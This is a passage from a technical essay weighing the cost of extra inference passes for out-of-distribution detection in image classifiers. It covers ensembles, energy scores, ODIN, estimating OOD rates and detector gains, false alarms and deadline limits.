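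The value of d must come from a comparison with the best one-pass score. In Xia and Bouganis's tests, averaging the energy scores of five ResNet-50s lowered FPR95 from 47.7% to 43.4%, so d is about 0.043 and L must exceed about 9.30 dollars. Comparing the ensemble with the softmax baseline instead would give d = 0.23 and a required loss of only 1.70 dollars, but one network with the energy score provides most of that benefit. If d is zero or negative, as it was for ODIN on several networks, no value of L justifies the extra passes.

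The rule leaves out two possible benefits. The first is fewer false alarms, since a developer can choose a threshold that misses as many OOD inputs as before but flags fewer ID inputs. Nearly all inputs are ID, so even a small improvement matters. If the better detector flags one percentage point fewer of the ID inputs, the 400 dollars pay for themselves once a false alarm costs more than 4 cents. The second benefit is more accurate classification, which only ensembles provide. Five ResNet-50s lowered the error rate from 19.0% to 16.3%, so even without better detection, the same four passes pay for themselves once a wrong label costs more than about 1.5 cents.

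Before deployment, r is hard to estimate because the developer has not yet seen the inputs. Hodge and colleagues describe the frequency of departures from the intended conditions as an open problem. If a check of 1,000 trial inputs finds no OOD ones, r could still be as high as 0.003 at 95% confidence, or it could be practically zero. The required loss in the first example could then be any amount from $2.70 upward. The share also changes over time. For example, a scratched lens can make every picture an OOD input until someone replaces the lens.

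Estimating d is even harder, because it depends on which OOD inputs arrive. In tests by Hassan and colleagues, ODIN raised AUROC by more than 20 points on resized scenes and lowered it slightly on textures. Data from the running system helps only if people label it, including the inputs that the detector accepted. If two detectors disagree on 15% of 400 OOD inputs, the standard error of d is about two percentage points. At r = 0.001, people would have to label about 400,000 inputs to find those 400.

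The loss per miss is an average, and many OOD inputs do no harm. Hodge and colleagues repeat an example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is out-of-distribution for its network but doesn't affect where the robot can drive. Counting every such input as a harmful miss would overstate the value of extra passes.

The rule does not work for missed deadlines. It assumes that each extra pass adds the same small loss, but a pass that makes an answer late can make it useless. The delay also affects familiar inputs, which outnumber the OOD inputs by 999 to 1 in the example. A developer could in principle multiply the probability of a late answer by the resulting loss, but that probability depends on rare combinations of processor load, temperature and input, and an estimate of it is not the guarantee required for a safety case. The developer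 should therefore first discard every detector whose worst-case time exceeds the deadline or whose weights do not fit in memory, and apply the rule only to the rest.
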